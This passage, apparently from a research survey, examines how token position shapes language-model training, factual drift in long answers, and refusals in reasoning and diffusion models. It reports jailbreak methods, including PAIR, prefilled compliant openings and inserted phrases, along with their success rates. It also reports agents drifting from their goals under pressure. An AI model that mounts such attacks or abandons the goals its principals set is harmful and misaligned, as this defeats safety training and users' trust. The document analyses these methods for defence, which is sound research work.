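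They then trained models on only the most uncertain 20% of tokens. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 7.7 points higher on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, than it did when trained on all tokens, and 11.0 points higher on the 2025 AIME. The 14-billion-parameter model gained about five points on each, and the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well with either method. Training on only the other 80% of tokens made results much worse.

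Entropy and ConfPO's confidence measure different things. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.90 and two others 0.05 each, the entropy is about 0.39, well below the threshold for a fork. But if the response in the training data continues with one of the two unlikely tokens, ConfPO would normally select that token.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, tested which tokens a reasoning model's success depends on by swapping tokens between a base model and its trained version. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, wrote solutions to AIME problems. Wherever the two models' probabilities for the next token differed by more than a set amount, the trained model chose that token instead, up to a fixed number of times. With a lightly trained model, replacing fewer than 40 tokens per solution, or about 4%, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the level the trained model reaches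 alone. A more strongly trained model had to replace about 280 tokens, or 8%, to raise accuracy to over 44%.

Swaps in the other direction had just as strong an effect. Swapping in about 29 tokens from the base model cut the lightly trained model's accuracy from 25.5% to below 8.3%. Most of these tokens looked reasonable to a human reader.

Accuracy rose steadily as the trained model got more turns, which always went to the earliest eligible positions. The first few turns had a measurable effect, but if a solution were settled at its start, accuracy would have jumped after those turns and then levelled off. By contrast, five words of apology removed nearly all harmful responses from the base models that Xiangyu Qi and colleagues tested. A base model can carry through a refusal after a single decision, but a proof or calculation needs many decisions along the way.

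The average difference between the two models was still highest near the start of a solution, fell in the middle and rose slightly at the end. But in individual solutions, large differences appeared throughout. An average that falls with position can therefore hide important decisions scattered throughout the response. The KL profiles for refusals are also averages, so they could hide such decisions too.

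### Separating position from uncertainty

The effects of position and uncertainty are hard to separate because early tokens are often uncertain. If a 100-token response has five uncertain tokens in its first ten and nine in the other 90, a method that selects uncertain tokens takes about 36% of its selection from the first tenth of the response. If the method works, the reason could be that the selected tokens are uncertain or that many of them come early.

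Two comparisons would separate the effect of uncertainty from that of position. The first keeps position fixed by drawing five tokens at random from the first ten and nine from the rest. If the uncertain tokens still train a better model than these do, uncertainty matters independently of position. The second keeps uncertainty fixed by comparing five uncertain tokens from the start with five equally uncertain ones from later. ConfPO's random selection matches the number of uncertain tokens but not their positions, so it can't rule out that part of the benefit comes from early tokens.

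*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) comes close to the first comparison in reinforcement learning for reasoning. It compares training on the first or last 20% of each response with training on the 20% of tokens with the highest or lowest attention entropy. The results show that attention entropy is not just a stand-in for position. However, attention entropy measures how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier text, which can be high even when the next word is certain, so the result doesn't automatically apply to forking tokens or ConfPO.

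Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a rough version of the second comparison in *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange*. They found that entropy was high at both ends of a maths solution and lower in between. They then replaced uncertain tokens with the model's next most likely choice and generated 32 continuations with and without the change. Replacements near the start changed accuracy considerably, and those near the end hardly did. So among uncertain tokens, early ones have more influence, probably because more of the solution still depends on them.

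Yet in Deng and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, giving extra weight to later tokens worked better than giving it to early tokens or to none. They suggest this is because uncertainty near the end is more closely tied to the final answer. Longer reasoning may also have helped by itself. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025), which presents the same analysis, reports that the models wrote 1,146 tokens on average when later tokens got the extra weight and 904 when early ones did.

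Researchers disagree about whether early tokens are uncertain. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes early tokens in reasoning as mostly confident. It also finds that the tokens that most affect a model's entropy during training are spread evenly over the response, and concludes that selecting tokens by position would discard useful signal throughout the response.

Alignment may explain part of this disagreement. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures uncertainty by the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens. A chapter in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) based on that work describes base models as starting with many options, which alignment cuts sharply early in a response. The same first token can therefore be uncertain for a base model and nearly certain for its aligned version,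 so a method that selects uncertain tokens will choose different positions depending on which model is used to measure uncertainty.

Deng and colleagues' results also mean that the tokens with the most influence on an answer aren't necessarily the best ones to train on. Giving early tokens more weight in preference training, as Shao and colleagues do, therefore needs separate evidence from trained models.

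## What goes wrong later in a long response?

The pastry answer in the previous section began with a sensible plan and went wrong near the end, though nobody had tampered with it. Longer responses contain more failures of this kind, but they also give a model more chances to fail, so the higher count doesn't prove that the model gets worse as it writes. Late-response drift is a decline in accuracy, safety or adherence to instructions as a response grows. To show it, a study has to find that the risk of failure per sentence or per claim rises.

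### How a constant risk adds up

Suppose each sentence has a 1% chance of containing a failure, whatever came before it. The chance that a 60-sentence response contains at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{60} \approx 0.45$$

A ten-sentence response would fail only 10% of the time, although the model is as reliable in its last sentence as in its first.

According to a well-known argument, the same arithmetic means that language models can't write long texts, because a 1% risk of error per token would leave only 37% of 100-token outputs free of errors. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that real models write many coherent pages and often correct themselves midway. It proposes that most of the risk comes from a few key tokens, while grammar and context largely determine the rest. If a 1,000-token response has ten key tokens with a 1% risk each and the others never fail, it has a 90% chance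 of being free of errors, compared with 0.004% if every token had a 1% risk.

The average rate of first failures can also fall over the course of a response without any response becoming safer. Suppose responses to half of all requests have a 2% risk of failing at each sentence, and the rest have no risk. The average risk is 1% at the first sentence. By the 60th, most of the risky responses have already failed, so the average risk among the responses that haven't failed is below 0.5%.

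Three other causes would make the risk rise within a response. Errors could lead to more errors, instructions could lose influence as the response gets longer, or the model could write the easy material first.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for errors that breed. If the risk with a clean history is $\bar q$ and each earlier error adds $c$ to the risk at every later step, the average risk at step $t$ is

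$$q_t \approx \bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}$$

With $\bar q$ = 1% and $c$ = 0.02, the risk reaches 3.2% at sentence 60, and the expected number of failures rises from 0.60 to 1.14. The chance of at least one failure is still 45%, because there is nothing to breed from until the first error. It therefore helps to look separately at responses that contain no mistakes so far:

| Cause | Risk late in a response | Late risk with no mistakes so far | A test that isolates it |
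|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | same as early | same as early | count failures per sentence at each position |
| Errors breed errors | higher | same as early | insert or repair an early error |
| Instructions lose influence | higher | higher | repeat the instruction partway through |
| Harder content comes later | higher | higher | ask for the later content first |

### False claims in long answers

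The best evidence that problems become more common later in a response concerns factual errors. *FActScore* (2023) split biographies written by InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search engine PerplexityAI into single facts, which people checked against Wikipedia. All three systems were less accurate later in the text. *FActScore* suggested that this may be because common facts come first and early errors lead to later ones. *Know When To Stop* (2024) found the same pattern in several versions of Llama-2, which tended to write correct facts before incorrect ones.

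Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the causes in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, using GPT-4o. When they asked for 100-word biographies, 94.5% of the facts were correct, compared with 90.5% for 500-word biographies. If the longer biographies contain the facts of the shorter ones and are equally dense in facts, about 10.5% of the facts in the added 400 words are wrong, compared with 5.5% in the first 100.

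Accuracy in these biographies fell from 97.1% in the first sentence, which usually just introduces the person, to 92.0% in the second. It averaged 90.8% over all sentences after the first.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested whether an early error causes later ones. They made the first sentence of a biography false, for example by changing a birth date, and let GPT-4o continue. Accuracy fell by half a percentage point in the second sentence and didn't fall over the whole continuation. They also tested the effect of length by asking for a 200-word section about the person's career after an early-life section of varying length. The career section was 92.5% accurate when it followed about 100 words and 92.3% accurate when it followed about 400.

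The amount GPT-4o had to write about one topic did affect its accuracy. Two 200-word sections on different topics were between 2.3 and 2.9 points more accurate than 400 words on a single topic, with the same topics used in both conditions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues call this facts exhaustion, because the model runs out of facts it has learned well and falls back on less certain ones.

A similar effect appears in models that describe images. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) reports that errors came earlier in the response when researchers cropped the image, or when they supplied two sentences of description and asked for other details. Both changes leave the model fewer easy details to describe, so it runs out of them sooner.

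The birth-date test may understate how much one error leads to others, since little else in a biography depends on the exact date. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, chose 111 answers in which the model had stated a wrong fact and then made at least one claim based on it. They replaced the wrong fact with the correct one and let the model continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

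However, replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong fact worked about as well. Part of the improvement may therefore come from choosing answers that had gone badly, since almost any fresh continuation would probably look better. The models also answered only 2 of the 111 questions correctly when asked again separately, so in most cases the early mistake wasn't what kept them from answering correctly.

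Committing to a wrong answer early can lead a model to make errors that it would otherwise avoid. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on questions that they often answered incorrectly. The models then justified their wrong answers with false claims. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognized 87%.

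*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) has the widest measurement by position, covering 11 open models and three benchmarks. It uses a statistical model to estimate how the share of false claims changes from the start of an answer to its end. The table shows the results for four sizes of Qwen3 on one benchmark. The last column is approximate because it applies the relative rise to the starting rate, and those two figures come from different fits.

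| Model | False claims at the start | Relative rise by the end | Implied false claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63% | 14% | 72% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27% | 87% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 97% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% | 153% | 28% |

The rate of false claims rises within a response. The relative rise is larger in bigger models, mainly because they start from a much lower rate. The largest model still makes far fewer false claims at the end of its answers than the smallest makes at the start, so these numbers don't support Chakrabarti's further conclusion that "bigger language models are less reliable".

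Chakrabarti also found that a false claim was more likely after another false claim than after a true one, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in Qwen3-8B. The effect remained when he used only answers that mixed true and false claims, so some topics being harder than others can't be the whole explanation. But difficulty also varies within an answer. Three claims in a row about someone's obscure early career may all be wrong because the model has learned little about that period, not because one error caused the next.

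Summaries are a useful comparison because the model is given the facts. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) divided long summaries of Wikipedia articles into fifths and scored how well the source supported each fifth. Averaged over eight article lengths, the score for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from about 0.75 in the first fifth to 0.62 in the last. The score for Mistral-7B-Instruct rose from 0.80 to 0.82, so writing one token after another doesn't always cause a decline.

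As the output grew, every model except Mistral shifted attention from the article to the summary it had already written. This fits the idea that distant text loses influence, though it is only a correlation across a few models. When Yang and colleagues had Llama summarize the article in pieces and then merge the results, the score for the last fifth rose from 0.64 to 0.75. That method keeps the source close to the text being written, but it also spreads the easy material more evenly.

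### Instructions and details that get lost

It is harder to show that models forget instructions as they write, because many stop early. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models for texts of up to 500 sections and set requirements for some sections, such as including a keyword or starting with a given letter. In the 500-section texts, 100 sections had requirements, and no model produced more than 40 that met them. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B produced fewer correct sections when asked for 500 sections than when asked for 200.

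But in a simpler task with 100 sections, GPT-4o mini wrote seven on average and Qwen2.5-7B wrote about ten. A missing section can't meet its requirement, so the totals count unwritten sections along with forgotten instructions. To show that the rate of forgetting rises, the study would have to report the share of written sections that met their requirements at each position.

The researchers also tracked the models' attention to the requirements and found that it peaked at the start of each new section. In one 40-section diary by Qwen2.5-3B, the peaks stopped after about 1,500 tokens and the text became repetitive. This pattern is consistent with fading instructions, but He and colleagues treat it as a correlation, and a model stuck in a loop would make little use of the instructions anyway.

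*LongProc* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks in which a fixed procedure determines every line of the output, such as listing the cities along a route, so that answers can be scored precisely. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score fell from 29.7% on tasks with about 500 tokens of output to 20.7% at 2,000 tokens and 5.3% at 8,000.

This decline is slower than a constant risk per token would produce if all the tasks were alike. In that case, a 29.7% chance of getting through 500 tokens would mean a 0.8% chance of getting through 2,000. The average mixes easy and hard tasks, so it can't show whether the risk rises as a response gets longer. Ye and colleagues also found more mistakes in later parts of the outputs, which is better evidence of a rising risk. But one wrong city can make the rest of the route wrong, so some of that rise comes from the task itself.

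Contradictions in stories show little sign of becoming more frequent as the story goes on. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find contradictions in stories written for 2,000 prompts, most of which asked for 8,000 to 10,000 words. The number of contradictions grew roughly in proportion to length, as it would if the risk were constant throughout. Evenly spread contradictions would be, on average, halfway through a story. The average position was between 34% and 49% of the way through for six of the seven types the paper lists, and 12% for the other.

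A constant rate of contradictions is better than it sounds, because each new sentence has more earlier text to contradict. But the checker found only 55% of the contradictions that the researchers planted in a separate test, and it could miss a larger share late in a story. The best model, GPT-5 with reasoning, averaged only 0.09 detected contradictions per story of about 9,000 words.

General quality may not fall much either. In *LIFEBench* (2025), quality most often peaked at around 512 or 1,024 words and then dropped, typically by less than one point.

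### Long agent runs

An agent carries out a task through many actions, and the model reads its earlier actions before taking each new one. Researchers can therefore measure the risk per step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* does so with a simple task that *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes as looking up numbers and keeping a running sum. Accuracy per turn fell as the run got longer.

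*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) then varied the share of errors in the model's history. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. This is the clearest evidence that earlier errors cause later ones, because only the history changed and the position stayed the same. Larger models lost less accuracy when the history was long, but size didn't help when the history was full of mistakes. Letting the model reason before each answer removed the effect of past mistakes, according to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*.

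Not every agent gets steadily worse. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), people marked where agents in industrial workflows made things up, and most cases fell in the middle of a run. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) reports that in research agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that set off later errors came early in the run. *LEAD* (2026) found that errors in long puzzles were concentrated on a few hard steps. If those steps come late, the error rate rises with position even though position isn't the cause.

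Goal drift is a change in what an agent is trying to achieve. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found some goal drift in every agent tested, over runs of more than 100,000 tokens in which the agents faced competing goals and pressure to abandon their original one. The paper links drift to a growing tendency to repeat patterns from the earlier text. The study measured drift per run, so it doesn't give the risk of drift at each action.

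In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), newer agents running a simulated hedge fund mostly kept to their goal under pressure, but they often drifted when they continued from the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted. The content of the history seems to have mattered more than its length.

### Refusals that turn into answers

There is little evidence on whether models become less safe late in a single response. The clearest case is still the coding model that sometimes refused and then complied without further prompting, and it doesn't show whether the risk grows with response length.

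*HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour in models' reasoning, calls it performative safety when a model adds warnings but provides the harmful information anyway. The grading instructions in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) count a response as compliance if it expresses concern and then gives the requested content. This yes-or-no label doesn't record where the response changes from expressing concern to complying.

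*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) does record how refusals are structured. Its annotators marked how each refusal opened and where it declined the request, which was sometimes only after an offer of help. But the responses were at most 128 tokens long, so the annotators would not have seen anything harmful after that point.

*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) may have the best dataset for measuring late harm, with about 29,000 prompts and responses labeled for harm token by token. A monitor trained on it performed nearly as well as detectors that process the full response, though it used only 18% of the tokens on average. Most harmful responses in the dataset therefore seem to be detectable early. But responses that turn harmful late could be too rare to affect that average much, and an early monitor would miss them.

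A direct study would let models finish their responses to sensitive requests without interference and label every sentence. It would then report, at each position, what fraction of the responses that had been safe until then turned harmful. Plain refusals are usually short, so the study would also need requests that lead to long, partly helpful answers. It would have to be large, because if one response in a thousand turned harmful late, 3,000 responses would contain only about three cases.

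### What a look at the opening misses

Testing only the openings of responses is misleading even if the risk of failure is the same in every sentence. If that risk is 1%, a judge who reads only the first ten sentences of 60-sentence responses finds a failure in 10% of them, although 45% contain one. The judge misses almost four in five of the responses that fail, and would miss a larger share if the risk rose along the response.

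A reward that depends mainly on the opening has the same weakness, and training reinforces it. In the example, 39% of the responses with a clean opening fail later but get the same reward as the flawless ones. Those failures lie past the reward's harm horizon, so the reward provides no signal for reinforcement learning to correct them.

Testers could instead read ten consecutive sentences from a random point in each response. They would find no more failures if the risk is constant, but over many responses they could tell whether it rises. They also need to report failures per sentence alongside failures per response. Otherwise a model that writes 60 sentences will look more than four times as unsafe as a model that writes ten with the same risk per sentence.

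## Where does the decision fall when a model reasons first or does not write from left to right?

In most of the models discussed so far, the first tokens of a response are also the first tokens generated, so experiments on them can't show whether refusals depend on a token's position in the text or on when it is generated. Position and generation order can differ in two other kinds of model. Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before the answer, so the first token of the answer may be the thousandth token generated. Diffusion language models can write the end of a response before its beginning.

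### From the first sentence of the reasoning to the last

A reasoning model writes its reasoning between two special markers and then writes the answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether the reasoning affects refusal or merely comes before it. They gave four open models 1,946 requests, ranging from clearly harmful to borderline. For each request they sampled five chains of reasoning, and for each chain they sampled five answers. They scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

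Suppose all five answers refuse after one reasoning chain and all five comply after another. The scores then vary a lot across the whole request, but not among answers that follow the same chain. Every model had some requests close to this pattern, so the reasoning does affect the outcome. For gpt-oss-20b, the standard deviation among answers that follow the same chain averaged only 0.003. Little remains to be decided by the time its answer begins, though the figure is low partly because the model refuses most requests anyway.

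To locate the decision within the chain, Yamaguchi and colleagues chose 32 requests for each of two models whose outcome depended almost entirely on the chain. They cut each chain after every sentence and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often settled the outcome. For a request about identity theft, answers averaged a compliance score of 0.98 after an opening sentence that treated the question as the model's own puzzle, and 0.00 after one that noted that someone was asking about it. The same sentences had similar effects in a second model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

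In gpt-oss-20b, by contrast, the outcome became more certain gradually over the whole chain. OpenAI trained that model to reason about written safety rules and then used reinforcement learning, while the distilled model only learned to imitate reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitation may produce "the form of deliberation without its full function". The two models also differ in size, so training may not explain the different results.

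A model's choice may also be detectable before its reasoning starts. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found that a linear probe could sometimes predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool before the model had written any tokens. Steering along the probe's direction flipped the choice in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often went on to justify the new choice in its reasoning. Calling a tool is a different decision from refusing, but the result gives reason not to assume that a model makes a decision at the point where its text discusses it.

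### Training eight tokens of reasoning

Safety training might need to change little beyond the opening of the reasoning, if that opening can determine the outcome. In *SAFEPATH*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained models to begin their reasoning about harmful requests with the words "Let's think about safety first". In the SFT loss from the first section, $w_t$ is 1 for the eight tokens of this phrase and 0 for everything after it. They trained the 8-billion-parameter distilled model on a mixture of these examples and ordinary maths solutions for 20 steps, which took a minute and a half.

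The training reduced the model's harmful-response rate on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, from 37.3% to zero. The rate fell from 95.0% to 26.3% against PAIR, an attack that rewrites a request until it works, and from 18.1% to 8.6% when the attacker supplied a compliant opening for the reasoning. The training also lowered accuracy on the MATH500 problems from 90.4% to 84.0%, but the model solved only one fewer of the 30 AIME problems.

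The phrase reduces harmful responses without committing the model to a judgement, so the model can still assess the request and go on to answer it. When Jeung and colleagues trained the same model to open with "I can't answer this question for safety reasons" instead, it gave even fewer harmful responses on another benchmark (2.0% against 7.7%), but it also started refusing maths problems, and its MATH500 accuracy fell to 75.8%. With "I think it's a harmful request", accuracy fell to 47.6%.

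The model also repeated the phrase later in its reasoning, without being trained to. The phrase appeared 0.22 times per maths problem, 1.71 times per StrongREJECT request and more than eight times per PAIR prompt. Jeung and colleagues interpret this as the model responding to danger as it arises. But language models also tend to repeat phrases they have already written, and the counts alone can't rule out that explanation.

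One experiment inserted a safety phrase at either the start or the end of untrained models' reasoning. Harmful-response rates were lower with the phrase at the start than at the end, by 30.4 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 18.1 points in the 8-billion one. However, the two phrases were worded differently, and a phrase at the end leaves no further reasoning in which to consider safety. The comparison therefore shows that the model needs room to reason after the phrase, but not that the phrase must come first.

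### The sentence after the restatement

*SafeKey* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) places the turning point slightly later. Reasoning models usually begin by restating the request, and Zhou and colleagues argue that the next sentence, which they call the key sentence, indicates how the response will end. The model tends to refuse after a sentence such as "Hmm, this is concerning" and to give a harmful answer after one that starts working on the task.

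They checked this by hand on 30 responses from a distilled model and 30 from the same model after safety training. All 60 began with a restatement. The next sentence indicated the outcome in 86.7% of responses from the first model and in all responses from the second. The key sentence was therefore a good predictor in this small sample, but nobody replaced it to see whether the outcome changed.

The restatement often contains enough information to recognize the danger. Zhou and colleagues collected 148 restatements from successful jailbreaks of the safety-trained model and asked the same model to judge each request from the restatement alone. It classified 80.4% of them as unsafe. Every request in this test was harmful, so a model that classified everything as unsafe would score 100%, and the figure is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate on harmless requests.

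Their training method adds two loss terms to ordinary SFT on safety reasoning during the last 40% of training. The first uses small classifiers that read the model's activations before the key sentence and predict whether the request is safe. Their prediction error is also used to update the language model, which makes harmful requests easier to detect from those activations. The classifiers are discarded after training. The second term trains the model to predict the key sentence from its restatement of the request, with the original request hidden.

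| | 7B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, distilled model | 51.9% | 49.5% | 36.9% |
| Harmful responses, after SFT | 25.6% | 23.2% | 17.6% |
| Harmful responses, after SafeKey | 17.8% | 16.3% | 11.1% |
| Safe XSTest requests answered, distilled model | 94.4% | 96.8% | 97.4% |
| Safe XSTest requests answered, after SFT | 77.2% | 82.6% | 87.4% |
| Safe XSTest requests answered, after SafeKey | 70.4% | 78.2% | 83.2% |

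The harmful-response rates cover six test sets, including one that supplies the first 20 tokens of a harmful response. On that set, SafeKey cut the 8B model's rate from 24.0% to 12.4%. The classifiers account for most of the improvement. Alone, they lowered the 8B model's average from 23.2% to 16.7%, while hiding the request lowered it only to 22.3%. Safety improved least when a classifier was applied to the whole response instead of the part before the key sentence. This supports training the model early in its reasoning, though it also led to more refusals of safe requests.

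### Refusal signals that vanish before the answer

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found a change at the other end of the reasoning. They trained a linear probe to predict refusal from a model's activations and applied it to every token from the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the probe's refusal score rose, stayed high through most of the reasoning, and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which close the reasoning and introduce the answer. They call this drop the refusal cliff. Better-aligned models, including Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

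They interpret the high score as an intention to refuse that something later suppresses. The probe's training data don't quite support that reading. The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so it can succeed by detecting harmfulness alone. The cliff could be the same shift from harmfulness to outcome that Zhao, Huang and colleagues found between the end of a request and the end of the template.

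This would also resolve a conflict with Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that the first sentence often settles the outcome in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the models with a cliff. The decision may already be predictable from the text while the probe still indicates harm.

Yin and colleagues also traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Switching off 3% of the heads brought harmful-response rates below 10%, which is evidence that those heads contribute to compliance. But the formula used to switch off a head scales its output at every token, so the experiment doesn't show that the heads have their harmful effect at the end.

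*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 100 conflicts of values, with an instruction to leave out the ethical concern. The model raised the concern in its reasoning in 83 cases and left it out of the answer in all 83. The requests weren't harmful and the model was following an instruction, so the result shows only that a concern raised in the reasoning needn't carry over into the answer.

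For training, Yin and colleagues selected examples by the size of the drop. If the score is 0.9 on the plateau and 0.2 at the end, the drop is 0.7. They fine-tuned two distilled models on the 700 examples with the largest drops, out of 40,000. On JailbreakBench, the 8B model's harmful-response rate fell from 32.0% to 5.0%, compared with 2.5% after training on all 40,000. Across both models and two benchmarks, the small set did two to five points worse than the full one. Yin and colleagues didn't compare it with 700 random examples, so the selection may matter less than it seems. SAFEPATH also needed a few hundred examples at most.

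In these distilled models, reasoning seems to cause some of the harm. Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and forced an answer, and the models refused more often. When Jeung and colleagues closed the reasoning immediately, the 7B model's harmful-response rate on StrongREJECT fell from 49.2% to zero, but its AIME score also halved.

Newer models don't show this. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 with reasoning on and off, and the share of requests they declined changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Reasoning did change how Qwen3-32B refused. Bare refusals fell from 18.3% to 8.9%, and more refusals gave ethical reasons.

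Reasoning can play a part in refusal even when the refusal rate doesn't change. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that both the activations and the written reasoning help maintain a refusal in one distilled model. Editing the activations had a much weaker effect when the original reasoning was kept than when the model could write new reasoning.

### How diffusion models write

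A diffusion language model starts with a fixed-length response made up entirely of blanks. At each step it predicts a token for every blank at once, and the software keeps some of the predictions, often the most confident ones. The model then predicts the remaining blanks again, using the tokens already filled in on both sides.

Suppose a response starts as five blanks. At step 1, the model might give "sorry" a probability of 0.8 at position 2 and no other word at any position more than 0.6, so the software fills in "sorry". At step 2, "I'm" becomes almost certain at position 1 because "sorry" comes after it.

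To train the model, developers hide a random share $\lambda$ of the tokens in an example response and have the model restore them:

$$L = -\frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} \log q_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{\text{visible}})$$

Here $q_\theta$ is the model's prediction for a hidden token, $x$ is the prompt and $y_{\text{visible}}$ is the part of the response that isn't hidden. The loss treats all positions alike, and during training the visible part ranges from almost none of the response to almost all of it.

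Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, found that LLaDA, an open diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, fills in its responses almost from left to right, although it could in principle write them in any order. When it wrote 128 tokens in 32 steps for each of 50 prompts, the average position of new tokens rose nearly linearly over the steps. Two other diffusion models showed the same tendency. Early positions are therefore still mostly filled in early steps, unless researchers force a different order.

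*A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), from the group behind SAFEPATH, measured the KL divergence between aligned and base versions of LLaDA on harmful answers to 150 requests, filling in the answers from left to right, by confidence or at random. In all three cases, KL was high over the first steps and then fell quickly. In random order, the first tokens filled in can come from anywhere in the answer, so the peak is tied to the first steps of writing rather than to the first positions in the text. The cautions about KL profiles from ordinary models apply here too.

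### The same text at different positions

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, kept the time fixed and varied the position. They inserted a sentence into the blank response before the first step and let the model write the rest. For aligned models, the sentence announced a list of steps. For base models, it was an apology and a refusal. These are the harmful-response rates on StrongREJECT, with responses of 128 tokens:

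| Model and inserted text | None | Token 1 | Token 16 | Token 32 | Token 64 | Token 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, aligned, compliance | 1.3% | 93.9% | 71.9% | 51.1% | 38.3% | 29.7% |
| Dream, aligned, compliance | 1.9% | 74.1% | 31.6% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| LLaDA, base, refusal | 86.3% | 7.7% | 16.6% | 35.1% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| Dream, base, refusal | 66.5% | 10.9% | 24.6% | 35.8% | 48.6% | 60.4% |

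Text present from the first generation step affects safety even when it sits far into the response. The effect is strongest at the beginning of the response, so position matters as well as the step at which the text appears. This is probably partly because position determines how much room there is for other text. A compliant sentence at token 96 leaves room for about two dozen tokens of instructions after it. A refusal at the same position leaves 95 tokens before it that the base model can fill with harmful content.

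Xie and colleagues got the opposite result with the same aligned LLaDA model. They inserted phrases at the first token and at tokens 40, 80, 120 and 160, and the attack succeeded more often the later they inserted the phrase. They conclude that middle tokens matter more for safety than the first ones.

However, the phrases at the first token expressed general agreement, while those in the middle, such as "The next step is", implied that instructions had already begun. The later such a phrase appears, the more earlier steps it implies. Wang and colleagues used the same sentence at every position, so theirs is the better test of position alone. Neither result suggests that one position is decisive for all kinds of text.

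Wang and colleagues also tested when a refusal has to be fixed in place. At a chosen step, they filled in "sorry" or "can't" if it was the model's top prediction at any blank. This reduced harm most during the first steps, and after step 8 it did little for the base models. But if refusal words are the top prediction less often at later steps, the method would intervene less often there, and that alone would weaken the effect.

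In 98% of the harmful LLaDA responses they examined, a refusal word was at some point the top prediction in one of the first 16 positions, but only 4.1% ended up with one. The refusal signal lasted 7.4 steps on average in these responses, compared with 21.3 in safe ones. As with the harm signals in earlier sections, a refusal signal didn't guarantee a refusal.

They used this to design a decoding rule that needs no further training and fills in a refusal word once the signal has stayed strong for three steps. On HarmBench requests disguised by an attack made for diffusion models, the rule reduced Dream's harmful-response rate from 26.5% to 12.8%, but LLaDA's only from 40.5% to 34.0%.

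### Training the middle, or every position

Xie and colleagues trained LLaDA to place a refusal between tokens 20 and 60. At each training step, they picked a safe sentence and a harmful one, and rewarded the model for

$$R = \max_{k} \log P(\text{safe sentence at } k) - \max_{k} \log P(\text{harmful sentence at } k)$$

where $k$ runs over that stretch of the response. The safe sentence includes a token that ends the response, which limits how much harm can follow a bad beginning. A KL penalty kept the model close to the original.

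They also trained a second model the same way but rewarded it at the first tokens. Across eight jailbreaks on AdvBench, as scored by their own judge, the original model gave harmful responses 65% to 80% of the time, the model rewarded at the first tokens 22% to 36%, and the model rewarded at middle tokens 4% to 14%. Since only the rewarded position differed, this is direct evidence that training the first tokens isn't always best.

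It's less clear that the model trained on middle tokens learned to reconsider. Xie and colleagues report that it sometimes began to comply, then produced the refusal in the middle. The rest of the response, they report, became "quirky and incoherent". Their scoring counts an incoherent answer as safe. They assumed an attacker who can only write prompts, so they didn't test what happens when someone fills in the middle directly.

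Jeung and colleagues trained a model for that case. They hid a random share of the tokens in harmful answers and taught the model to put the end-of-response token in every blank. On safe answers, it learned to restore the original tokens. Because the hidden share varied, the model was trained to stop whether almost none or almost all of a harmful answer was already written. The table gives harmful-response rates for LLaDA after different kinds of additional training. In the last column, the attacker supplies a harmful answer with blanks for the model to fill.

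| Additional training | PAIR | Opening supplied | Answer with blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 69.6% | 82.9% |
| Ordinary refusals | 65.4% | 65.8% | 79.6% |
| Preference pairs | 32.3% | 9.0% | 45.0% |
| End token in any blank | 12.3% | 1.9% | 1.3% |

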